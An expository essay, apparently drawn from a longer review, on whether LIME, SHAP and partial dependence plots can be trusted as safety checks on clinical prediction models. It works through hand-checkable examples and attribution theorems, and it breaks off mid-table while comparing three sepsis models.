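# Whether post hoc explanations can be trusted as a safety check on clinical machine learning models

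## What post hoc explanations are and what a safety check requires

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease now, or that some event, such as a stroke, will follow within a stated time. Doctors have long used simple models. SCORE2, for example, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol. A cardiologist who doubts the estimate can look up the weight the formula gives each input and see where the number came from.

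Many newer models do not allow this. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and a neural network may have millions of weights. Doctors who could read every weight in the network would still not know why one patient scored 31% and the next 12%, because the number of parameters exceeds the scope of human short-term memory (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). Such a model is usually called a black box.

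A post hoc explanation is a description of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate method. Three methods are common for models that use tables of patient data. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs similar to one patient's. SHAP divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which are numbers that measure each input's contribution to one prediction.

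The alternative is a model that people can read by design, such as a short decision tree or a regression with a handful of inputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021 under the title *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, draw the line as follows. In a readable model, the explanation is the very function that makes the prediction. With a post hoc explanation there are two functions: the black box, which goes on making the predictions, and a simpler approximation, which a second algorithm fits to the black box's outputs and not to the original data. The approximation cannot match everywhere, since a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. (This describes LIME best. SHAP and partial dependence plots average the model's outputs instead of fitting a stand-in, but the result is still a summary that leaves things out.)

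The line between readable and unreadable models is not always clear. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, point out that a logistic regression with hundreds of inputs can be impossible for anyone to read, while a suitably constrained neural network may be readable, so readability depends partly on the reader.

### Judging the model and judging the explanation

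Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A sepsis model with good discrimination puts most of the patients who will develop sepsis near the top of the ward's list. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients it gives a 10% risk of stroke will have one.

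A model can rank patients well and still predict the wrong risks, because halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. All ten had an AUC of about 0.84 after the researchers removed two inputs that more or less gave the answer away. Yet in the models trained with extra weight on the heart-attack cases, the predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. Refitting two of the models without the weights brought the error below half a percentage point. Attributions don't directly reveal this kind of fault, because SHAP divides up an inflated risk the same way it divides up a correct one.

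The extra weight was meant to deal with class imbalance, where one outcome, usually the disease, is much rarer than the other. Only 25,108 of the 442,067 respondents (5.7%) had had a heart attack, so a model that predicted that nobody had had one would have been right 94% of the time. Lung cancer, the example in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, is also rare in the general population, and late diagnosis makes it deadly.

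One measure of an explanation's quality is faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does. Faithfulness is hard to measure for a black-box model because nobody can read the model to check the explanation against it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining a readable model whose exact importances they could look up. LIME's list of the model's ten strongest heart-attack predictors shared only about six with the true list. This test was not quite fair to LIME, because it ranked predictors over the whole survey, while LIME is meant to explain predictions for single patients.

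Stability is how little an explanation changes across repeated runs or similar patients when the model is the same. LIME generates artificial patients around the real one, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in this sampling can give the same patient a different explanation.

Consistency is how similar explanations are across different models trained for the same task. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three image models on 1,190 lung CT scans and found that the models' predictions correlated at about 0.99 while their LIME maps correlated at about 0.25 or less. They conclude that the models reached the same diagnoses in different ways. They may be right, but noise in LIME would also lower the correlations between maps, and the study does not separate the two causes. Low consistency also does not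 show that any of the explanations is wrong, since two sound models can rely on different inputs.

### Three uses of an explanation as a check

A safety check is a procedure meant to reveal errors in a model or its predictions before they harm a patient. People propose using post hoc explanations as safety checks at three moments, and the circumstances differ enough that success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

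Before release, the developer or an outside auditor has the model, the data and time to examine them. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, recommend using explanations at this stage as a sanity check that goes beyond performance. Their example is an X-ray model from Mount Sinai hospital that performed much worse elsewhere. Its predictions depended on which machine had taken the image, because the hospital used a particular machine for its high-risk intensive-care patients. Testing on more patients from Mount Sinai would not have exposed the fault, since the choice of machine did predict risk there. For the developer, the check therefore succeeds if it finds a fault that ordinary performance tests missed, early enough to retrain the model or drop it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*,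 add that rejecting implausible models at this stage avoids expensive trials of tools that would not have worked.

A clinician treating one patient has a single prediction, a single explanation and perhaps a minute to review them. The model may be wrong about this patient even if it is excellent on average. The hope is that the clinician will see which inputs drove the prediction and notice a problem, such as an unusual pattern in a patient unlike those in the training data. The check succeeds if the clinician overrules the model more often when it is wrong, without also overruling it more often when it is right. Making the clinician feel better informed is not enough. The most worrying failure is over-reliance, which means following the model's output when it is wrong.

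A model that was sound when a hospital adopted it can later become unreliable if the patients change, a laboratory switches units or a new disease arrives. To detect this, staff could track the average attributions from week to week and look into any input whose influence jumps. They could also collect clinicians' reports of odd explanations. This is closer to the proposal of Cinà and colleagues, in which individual users find problems and escalate them, though they support it with argument rather than measurements. Either method would succeed if it caught the decline sooner than the hospital could by waiting for outcomes and counting the errors. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that clinical practices already use heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction, for quality assurance of software that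 reads X-rays. The study it describes found the heatmaps worse than radiologists at locating disease.

An auditor can score any of these checks like a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of faulty models (or wrong predictions) that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it does not flag. Both matter. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, ten of which have a serious fault, and the explanations look wrong for eight of the ten faulty models and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Sensitivity is 80%, but because specificity is only 70%, just eight of the 35 flagged models, fewer than one in four, are faulty.

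False alarms of this sort are easy to produce. Carriero and colleagues simulated hospital patients and trained a model on 20,000 of them to diagnose kidney disease. On 100,000 new cases, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and good calibration. However, its SHAP plot showed older age lowering the risk, although age raises it in the simulation. This happened because old age and kidney disease both make people more likely to be in hospital, so younger inpatients are more likely to be there because of kidney disease. The plot also ranked an insulin prescription as the strongest predictor, although insulin has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. The prescription indicated diabetes, which was not in the data. A doctor reviewing this plot would probably reject a model that works for hospital patients. But the same doctor would be right to object if someone proposed using the model in general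 practice, where the age pattern would probably not hold.

A safety check also requires someone to act on the alarm. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre, in which software monitored calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classified one as a cardiac arrest. The software missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers and recognised them faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. These alerts concerned patients rather than faults in a model, but both kinds depend on someone acting on them. Hildt thinks the lack of any explanation and the fairly high number of false alerts may each have put the dispatchers off, though no study has examined their reasons.

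### The dispute over explanations

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main positions. Under the Validation View, a clinician may rely on a black box once it has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Under the Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the model produced its output.

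The best-known statement of the first position is a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, which calls current explanation methods a "false hope". They accept that developers can learn something about a model in general from explanations. They object to using explanations to justify a single prediction, because the user has no good way to judge whether a given explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. A heatmap of a lung shows which region was important, but not what about that region mattered. Clinicians will probably assume it was whatever they would have found important, and so feel reassured. Holm calls this the interpretability gap. Ghassemi and her co-authors instead want rigorous validation across many different populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not bear the errors. Medicine already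 accepts drugs whose mechanism is unknown on the basis of randomised trials.

In a talk the year before, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi described experiments in which medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from a machine, but followed it just as much as novices did. She concluded that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of who was in its training data, and that explanations still belong in audits and monitoring.

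Babic and colleagues argue that because a post hoc explanation comes from an approximation of the model, its reasons are not necessarily those behind the prediction. The explanation gives users what they call "ersatz understanding", the impression of knowing how the model works without the knowledge. They also expect that very similar patients will sometimes receive very different explanations, and that even experts could not account for the differences. They make an exception for researchers, who may use many rough approximations to generate hypotheses or improve a system. They advise regulators to use clinical trials of how a device performs in its users' hands, at least for some higher-risk devices. For decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they favor models that are readable from the start, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

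Amann and colleagues argue that even a validated and certified model will be wrong about some patients, so a doctor who disagrees with it needs a way to tell which of the two is mistaken. If an explanation shows that the model relied on inputs that make no clinical sense, the doctor can set the prediction aside and report the case to the developer. They argue that withholding such a tool when it exists would knowingly weaken the doctor's ability to prevent harm. They concede that explanations will mostly help catch systematic errors, such as those caused by a group of patients missing from the training data, and will help much less with random ones.

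They also argue that doctors and patients may need to know what a recommendation was based on when courts decide liability. Babic and colleagues think an inexact approximation is at least as likely to lead an investigator away from the source of a mistake as towards it. Holm sides with the Explanation View mainly because patients need reasons to share in decisions about their care, rather than because explanations help catch errors. A woman whom a model advises to have both breasts removed cannot share in the decision if nobody can tell her why, even if the model is never wrong.

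More recent defenders, such as Hatherley and colleagues, accept that post hoc explanations are approximations and not fully faithful to the model. They reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either, yet medicine relies on them. They also accept that explanations may fail to reveal a model's dependence on a spurious signal, a pattern with no medical bearing on the disease, but maintain that clinicians may still get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. This is nearly the reverse of the position held by Ghassemi, who trusts explanations in an audit but not at the bedside.

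Cinà and colleagues reply to her more directly. They say validation should happen in any case, so nobody has to choose between it and explanation. They also think the heatmap objection applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation based on a health record singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, the doctor knows what those are and can judge whether they ought to matter. This is a fair point about tabular models, but it holds only if those two values really did drive the prediction, and whether the explanation shows that depends on how the method calculates its numbers.

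## How LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots work

LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots work by giving a trained model made-up patients and recording the risks it predicts. None of them requires access to the model's internals. They differ in which made-up patients they use and how they combine the results, and these differences alone can produce different numbers for the same patient and model.

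The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from two yes-or-no inputs, smoking and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a disease of narrowed airways that smoking often causes:

risk = 0.01 + 0.04 × smoker + 0.02 × COPD + 0.03 × smoker × COPD

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the numbers are illustrative. The last term is an interaction, which adds extra risk only for people who both smoke and have COPD. The model gives a risk of 0.01 for someone with neither factor, 0.03 for COPD alone, 0.05 for smoking alone, and 0.10 for both. The prediction to be explained is for a patient with both.

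One way to measure how much smoking contributes to the 0.10 risk is to change the patient's smoking input to 0, which lowers the risk to 0.03, a drop of 0.07. Changing the COPD input alone to 0 lowers the risk to 0.05, a drop of 0.05. The two drops add up to 0.12, more than the whole risk, because each includes the 0.03 interaction. Any method that reports one number per input needs a rule for handling that 0.03, and there is no single correct rule.

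### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave roughly like a simple one near a single case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make up a large number of artificial patients by changing some of the real patient's values.
2. Run the black-box model on each of them.
3. Give each artificial patient a weight, larger for those who resemble the real patient.
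4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the black box's outputs, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, the sum runs over the artificial patients z, and π(z) is the weight of each. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits how many inputs the explanation lists. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the artificial patient and the real one, and σ is the kernel width. With a small width, only near-copies of the real patient affect the fit, while a very large width gives all the artificial patients about the same weight.

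The smoking model allows only four kinds of patient. If all four get equal weight, each fitted coefficient is the difference between two average risks. The average risk is 0.075 for the two kinds of smoker and 0.02 for the two kinds of non-smoker, so LIME's coefficient for smoking is 0.055. The same calculation for COPD gives 0.065 − 0.03 = 0.035. In effect, LIME splits the interaction equally between the two inputs.

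The complete fitted model is 0.0025 + 0.055 × smoker + 0.035 × COPD. It predicts 0.0925 for the patient instead of 0.10, and it is also off by 0.0075 for the other three combinations, because adding separate terms for smoking and COPD cannot reproduce an interaction between them. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model being explained is strongly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the artificial patients and showing the result to the user.

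If the weights are 1 for the patient's own combination, 0.1 for the two that differ in one input and 0.01 for the one that differs in both, the coefficients become 0.067 and 0.047, close to the drops of 0.07 and 0.05. The coefficients also depend on how the artificial patients are drawn. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, describe the original software as drawing each input from its own distribution in the data. If 20% of people smoke and 10% have COPD, most of the artificial patients have neither, and equal weights then give coefficients of 0.043 and 0.026.

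*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses how the standard software handles numerical inputs such as age by default. The software cuts each one into four bins at the quartiles, a step users may not expect. It makes 5,000 artificial patients by picking a bin at random for each input and then a value inside the bin. The linear model takes as input only whether each value falls in the same bin as the real patient's.

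By default, LIME groups numeric values into bins, so its charts have labels such as "Age > 73.00", in an example from *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*. A 74-year-old and a 90-year-old whose other values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them very different risks. A 72-year-old and a 74-year-old may get quite different explanations.

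The default kernel is also wide. The software sets the width to the square root of 0.75 times the number of inputs, and an artificial patient's weight depends only on how many inputs fall in a different bin from the real patient's. An artificial patient who differs in every input therefore still gets exp(−2/3), or 51%, of the weight of one who matches in every input, however many inputs there are. This makes the explanation a good deal less local than the method's name suggests.

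A narrower kernel would be more local, but Garreau and von Luxburg show that changing the width can change the sign of a coefficient. They call this worrying and recommend large widths partly because of it. Amoukou and Brunel explained the same random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with a standard width and then with half that width, using data on 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. In a hospital, the same effect could make high blood pressure appear to lower a patient's risk of stroke, and a doctor might blame the model when the cause was a setting in LIME. Amoukou and Brunel point out that nobody knows the true local importance in real data, so the width can't be tuned to match it.

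Random sampling is an easier problem to fix. Each run draws new artificial patients, so the explanation varies between runs unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that determines the draws (*Green LIME* (2025)). *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) dealt with this by running LIME 20 times for each case. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of artificial patients grows, so a larger sample reduces the variation itself, whereas fixing the seed only repeats the same random error. Neither remedy changes the bins or the width, so a LIME explanation can be perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on arbitrary settings.

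LIME's software draws each input separately when it creates artificial patients, so these patients don't preserve the correlations in the data. Some will be 30-year-olds who have smoked for 50 years. The black box predicts a risk for them too, and LIME fits its linear model to those predictions.

### SHAP

SHAP divides the gap between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for this division from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to share a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

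To apply the rule, SHAP must estimate what the model would predict from only some of the patient's inputs. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people, called the background data, and averages the resulting predictions. This average is the value function, v(S), where S is the set of inputs that keep the patient's own values.

Take a background in which 20% of people smoke and 10% have COPD, independently of each other. There are four values to work out:

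- With nothing known, v is the average risk: 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0206.
- With only smoking known, v is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.055.
- With only COPD known, v is 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.044.
- With both known, v is the patient's own risk, 0.10.

SHAP then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in the prediction. If smoking comes first, the prediction goes from 0.0206 to 0.055 to 0.10, so smoking gets 0.0344 and COPD gets 0.045. If COPD comes first, the prediction goes from 0.0206 to 0.044 to 0.10, so COPD gets 0.0234 and smoking gets 0.056. Each input gets more credit when it comes second because its change then includes most of the interaction. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages them, which gives 0.0452 to smoking and 0.0342 to COPD. These add up to 0.0794, the difference between 0.0206 and 0.10.

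With more inputs, the attribution φ of input i is the same average over every possible order:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which those in S come before i and the others come after.

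The number of sets doubles with each extra input and reaches about a billion for 30 inputs, so programs usually approximate the sum or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted linear regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if it uses a particular formula for the weights. This formula gives the most weight to artificial patients who share almost all or almost none of the real patient's values.

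They also prove that, for a given value function, Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They call the last condition consistency, but it does not concern agreement between different models. This uniqueness is an advantage over LIME, though later theorems limit what a user can infer from such attributions. The proof also leaves open the choice of value function, which in practice strongly affects the attributions.

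#### The choice of background data

Suppose a chest clinic uses the same model, and half of its patients smoke and 40% have COPD, again independently. Their average risk is 0.044. With these patients as the background, the calculation attributes 0.0305 to smoking and 0.0255 to COPD for the same patient, whose risk is still 0.10. Both attributions are at least a quarter lower than before because the patient is less unusual compared with this group.

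If SHAP compares a patient with others in a clinic where everybody smokes, the attribution for smoking will be exactly zero. This is correct, because SHAP explains why the patient's prediction differs from the group's average, and smoking can't account for a difference among smokers. But a doctor who sees the zero could easily conclude that the model ignores smoking.

Lundberg and Lee show that in any linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the background average. A patient whose blood pressure equals the average therefore gets an attribution of zero for blood pressure, even if it is the model's strongest predictor.

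*Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* cites earlier work in which larger background sets generally made SHAP more stable. Developers also have to choose which patients to include in the background, and those who rebalance their data because a disease is rare may change it unintentionally. A SHAP chart that does not identify its background is therefore incomplete, like a percentage increase without a starting figure.

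#### Marginal and conditional averaging

So far smoking and COPD have been independent, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that of every 100 people in the background, 8 smoke and have COPD, 12 smoke but don't have COPD, 2 have COPD but don't smoke, and 78 have neither. The overall rates of smoking and COPD are still 20% and 10%, but COPD is now much more common among smokers than non-smokers. There are two ways to fill in an unknown input.

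Marginal averaging draws the missing value from everyone in the background, while conditional averaging draws it only from people who match the patient on the known inputs. If smoking is known and COPD is not, the chance of COPD under marginal averaging is 10%, and v is 0.055 as before. Under conditional averaging the chance is 40%, because eight of the 20 smokers have COPD, and v rises to 0.07. If COPD is known and smoking is not, marginal averaging gives a v of 0.044. Conditional averaging gives 0.086, because eight of the ten people with COPD smoke.

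The average risk is now 0.0224. Marginal SHAP gives 0.0443 to smoking and 0.0333 to COPD, while conditional SHAP gives 0.0308 to smoking and 0.0468 to COPD. The two versions rank the two inputs in opposite order, even though the model, the patient and the data are identical.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average, but then suggest assuming that inputs are independent to simplify the calculation. That assumption turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Amoukou and Brunel note that researchers still dispute which is right, and each has a serious drawback. Marginal averaging runs the model on unrealistic patients when inputs are correlated. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) stress this problem for medical data in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*. Conditional averaging can credit an input that the model doesn't use. For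 example, if the model were 0.01 + 0.04 × smoker, conditional SHAP would still give COPD 0.012, because people with COPD are more likely to smoke.

For a safety check, the marginal version seems the better choice. An auditor wants to know what the model uses, and an attribution for an input the model does not use would send the auditor looking for a fault that isn't there. The drawback is that the marginal version's results depend partly on predictions for people who could not exist.

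### Partial dependence plots

Partial dependence plots are older than the other two methods and simpler. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed them as a way to see how a model's predictions vary with one or two inputs at a time. To get one point on the curve, the program takes a data set, sets the chosen input to the same value for everyone, leaves everything else alone and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for other values:

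PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x, the other inputs of person i)

The sum runs over all N people. On the first background, with 20% smokers and 10% with COPD, setting everyone to non-smoker gives an average risk of 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.012. Setting everyone to smoker gives 0.055. This equals SHAP's value for a patient known only to smoke, because marginal SHAP does the same calculation when one input is known. The rise of 0.043 is the 0.04 for smoking plus a tenth of the interaction, since a tenth of the people have COPD. For COPD, the plot rises from 0.018 to 0.044.

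On the chest clinic's background, the partial dependence plot for smoking rises by 0.052, from 0.018 to 0.07. This background makes the rise larger but the SHAP value smaller. SHAP measures from the clinic's average, which the patient now resembles more. The partial dependence plot always measures from non-smokers, and its rise includes more of the interaction because more people have COPD.

Partial dependence plots are most useful for numerical inputs, where they can reveal a threshold. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* has an example based on 1,189 people, some with heart disease. One input is ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise that suggests the heart muscle is short of blood. The predicted risk rises gradually with mild ST depression, climbs steeply beyond 2 mm and levels off at about 0.7 above 3 mm. A cardiologist can compare this curve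 with what is known about the test, which would be hard to do from one patient's attributions.

#### Unrealistic combinations

Setting everyone's age to 30 for a partial dependence plot can create a 30-year-old who has smoked for 50 years, just as setting everyone's weight to 45 kg can create a 45 kg person who is two metres tall. The training data include nobody like them, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable, yet these predictions count as much in the average as any others. The more correlated the inputs, the more such cases contribute to the curve.

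Friedman rejected the alternative of averaging only over people who actually have the value in question, because the curve would then also reflect the effects of correlated inputs. A plot for COPD would show risk rising partly because people with COPD tend to smoke, and it would show a rise even if the model did not use COPD. The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP, which arose sixteen years later, is the same one.

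#### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose a model predicts that a drug raises the risk of readmission from 10% to 16% in patients with kidney disease and lowers it from 10% to 4% in everyone else. If half of the patients have kidney disease, the average predicted risk is 10% without the drug and (16% + 4%) / 2 = 10% with it. The drug changes every patient's predicted risk by six percentage points, but the partial dependence plot is flat, so an auditor would probably conclude that the model does not use the drug.

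Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) produced this effect with a real learning algorithm in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They simulated 1,000 cases. In about half of them, the outcome rose by 5 for each unit increase in an input, and in the rest it fell by 5. A boosted-tree model learned both patterns, but its partial dependence plot suggested no meaningful relationship between the input and the outcome.

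They propose drawing a separate curve for each case instead of only the average, and call the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. On the simulated data, this made the rising and falling curves clearly visible. They also applied the method to Boston house prices, where the average curve for building age was nearly flat. But many individual curves rose or fell, and colouring them by home size showed that age tended to raise the predicted price in areas with larger homes and lower it elsewhere.

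ICE plots don't prevent unrealistic combinations, since each curve still includes values that the person could not have. But Goldstein and colleagues mark each person's true value on the curve, so a viewer can at least see how far the other points are from it. For a clinical model, it seems careless to publish the average without the individual curves, since the same calculation produces both. With thousands of patients, the lines become unreadable, and a random sample is more useful.

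### Comparing the results

All the calculations for the smoking model use the same formula, and the SHAP rows assume independent inputs.

| Calculation | Smoking | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in this patient's predicted risk if the input changes to "no" | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| LIME, equal weights on the four combinations | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| LIME, narrow kernel | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| SHAP, 20% smokers and 10% with COPD | 0.0452 | 0.0342 |
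| SHAP, 50% smokers and 40% with COPD | 0.0305 | 0.0255 |
| Rise in partial dependence, 20% and 10% | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Rise in partial dependence, 50% and 40% | 0.052 | 0.035 |

All of these numbers are correct, but the largest figure for smoking is more than twice the smallest because the calculations compare the patient with different people and divide the interaction differently. Smoking ranks first in every row for this model, but with more inputs and stronger interactions the order can also change, as it did when smoking and COPD were correlated.

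SHAP and LIME can also disagree considerably on a less artificial model, as the heart disease example in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* shows. For one patient with a low predicted risk, SHAP ranked the type of chest pain as the strongest reason for the prediction, at −0.15. LIME gave it only −0.02 and ranked the absence of chest pain during exercise first, at −0.13. A doctor who saw only one of the charts would not know that the two methods disagreed.

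### Why none of the outputs is a causal effect

All of the numbers in the table describe how the model's output depends on its inputs, not how smoking or anything else affects the patient. Smoking's contribution of 0.0452 therefore does not mean that giving up smoking would lower the patient's risk by 0.0452, and the same limit applies to every other row.

One reason is that a model learns whatever patterns help it predict, and an input can predict a disease without causing it. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, insulin prescription was the top predictor of kidney disease only because it indicated diabetes. Changing the smoking input from 1 to 0 also doesn't reproduce the effect of quitting. Someone who quits today becomes a former smoker with damaged lungs, whereas the model's prediction for a 0 comes from people recorded as non-smokers, many of whom never started. The first row also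 holds COPD fixed, although smoking is a major cause of it. Someone who had never smoked might not have developed COPD, so the true effect of a lifetime of smoking could be larger than any figure in the table.

Salih and colleagues showed the same thing with real data. They trained four kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using ten inputs from 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The models had similar accuracy, but SHAP ranked some inputs very differently. Body mass index, for example, came third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. When they used LIME to explain the four predictions for one participant, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Alcohol can't both raise and lower the same person's risk, so at least two of the four signs are unreliable as evidence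 of how alcohol affected this person, though they may still describe the models accurately.

If a chart shows that a harmful habit lowers the risk, the model may be faulty, it may have found a real pattern that isn't causal, or the explanation method may have produced the sign by itself. A doctor can't tell which from the chart alone, so someone also has to check the data and the settings.

### Image heatmaps and written rationales

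Some experiments with clinicians use other kinds of explanation. GradCAM makes heatmaps for neural networks that read images. The later layers of such a network produce many coarse maps, each showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs. GradCAM calculates how much a small change in each map would alter the score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia, adds up the maps using those numbers as weights, and colours the areas where the total is positive. A written rationale is a language model's account of why it gave an answer. The model generates the rationale word by word, just as it generates the answer, without separately measuring which facts about the patient affected the answer. A rationale can therefore be fluent and medically sensible but still describe poorly how the model reached its conclusion.

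## What mathematical results say about feature attributions

An auditor wants to use the numbers in a SHAP chart to infer facts about the model, such as whether a blood test result affects its output. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof doesn't help with this inference. Later theorems address it directly, and most of them are discouraging.

### Zero attributions

SHAP can give an input an attribution of zero even when the prediction depends entirely on that input. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. If a model has a single input, f(x) = x, and x is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the average prediction is 0.5. At x = 0.5 the prediction is also 0.5, so the attribution of x is zero, although any change in x changes the prediction by the same amount.

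The same thing can happen with a laboratory value. Suppose a model predicts death from sepsis using only lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The predicted risk rises in a straight line from 10% at 1 mmol/L to 30% at 3 mmol/L, and a hospital's patients are spread evenly over that range. A patient at the average, 2 mmol/L, gets a predicted risk of 20% and an attribution of zero for lactate. If the laboratory mixed up two samples and the patient's lactate is really 3 mmol/L, the prediction is ten percentage points too low. A doctor who took the zero to mean that lactate didn't matter would not think to repeat the test. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) has a similar example, in which height and weight both get zero because the person's values equal the averages used for comparison.

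A non-zero attribution is more useful. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that an input the model ignores always gets zero attribution under marginal averaging. Revealing the value of such an input never changes the prediction, whichever other inputs are already known, so every term in SHAP's sum is zero. So if an attribution calculated exactly in this way is non-zero, the input must affect the model's output for some combination of input values, though those values may be very different from the patient's.

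"The model ignores this input" can also mean several things, which *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sets out formally. The model may ignore the input for every patient, ignore it only within some range around this patient, or just have a slope of zero at this patient's exact value. For example, if predicted risk is lowest at a body mass index of 25 and rises on either side, the slope is zero for a patient at 25, even though gaining or losing weight would raise the prediction. The lactate example shows that a SHAP value of zero does not establish even the weakest of these claims.

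### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a much more general result. It applies to any attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions for a patient add up to the gap between that patient's prediction and the average prediction:

Σ φ(i) = f(x) − average of f

A method is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each:

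φ(i) for f + g = φ(i) for f + φ(i) for g

SHAP with marginal averaging has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the patient. LIME is not complete, because its coefficients don't have to add up to the gap. The theorem therefore doesn't cover LIME, but that isn't evidence that LIME does any better.

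The set-up resembles a diagnostic test. A user has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether the predicted risk would rise if this patient's lactate were slightly higher. The user can't see the model, so they answer by applying a rule to the attributions, such as "yes if the attribution for lactate is above 0.05". The theorem applies to any rule and concerns its sensitivity and specificity on the models for which it does worst.

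The theorem shows that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 100%. Random guessing also gives a total of 100%. For example, someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. With either approach, a user can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

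Three sepsis models that use only lactate show why. The patients' lactate levels are again spread evenly between 1 and 3 mmol/L, so a fifth of the patients fall between 1.8 and 2.2. Within that range, each model's output is a linear function of lactate.

| Model | Risk at 1.8 | Risk at 2.0 | Risk at 2.2 | Risk outside the band | Average risk | Attribution at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 14% | +16 points |
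| Flat | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 14% | +16 points |
| Falling | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 14% | +16 points |

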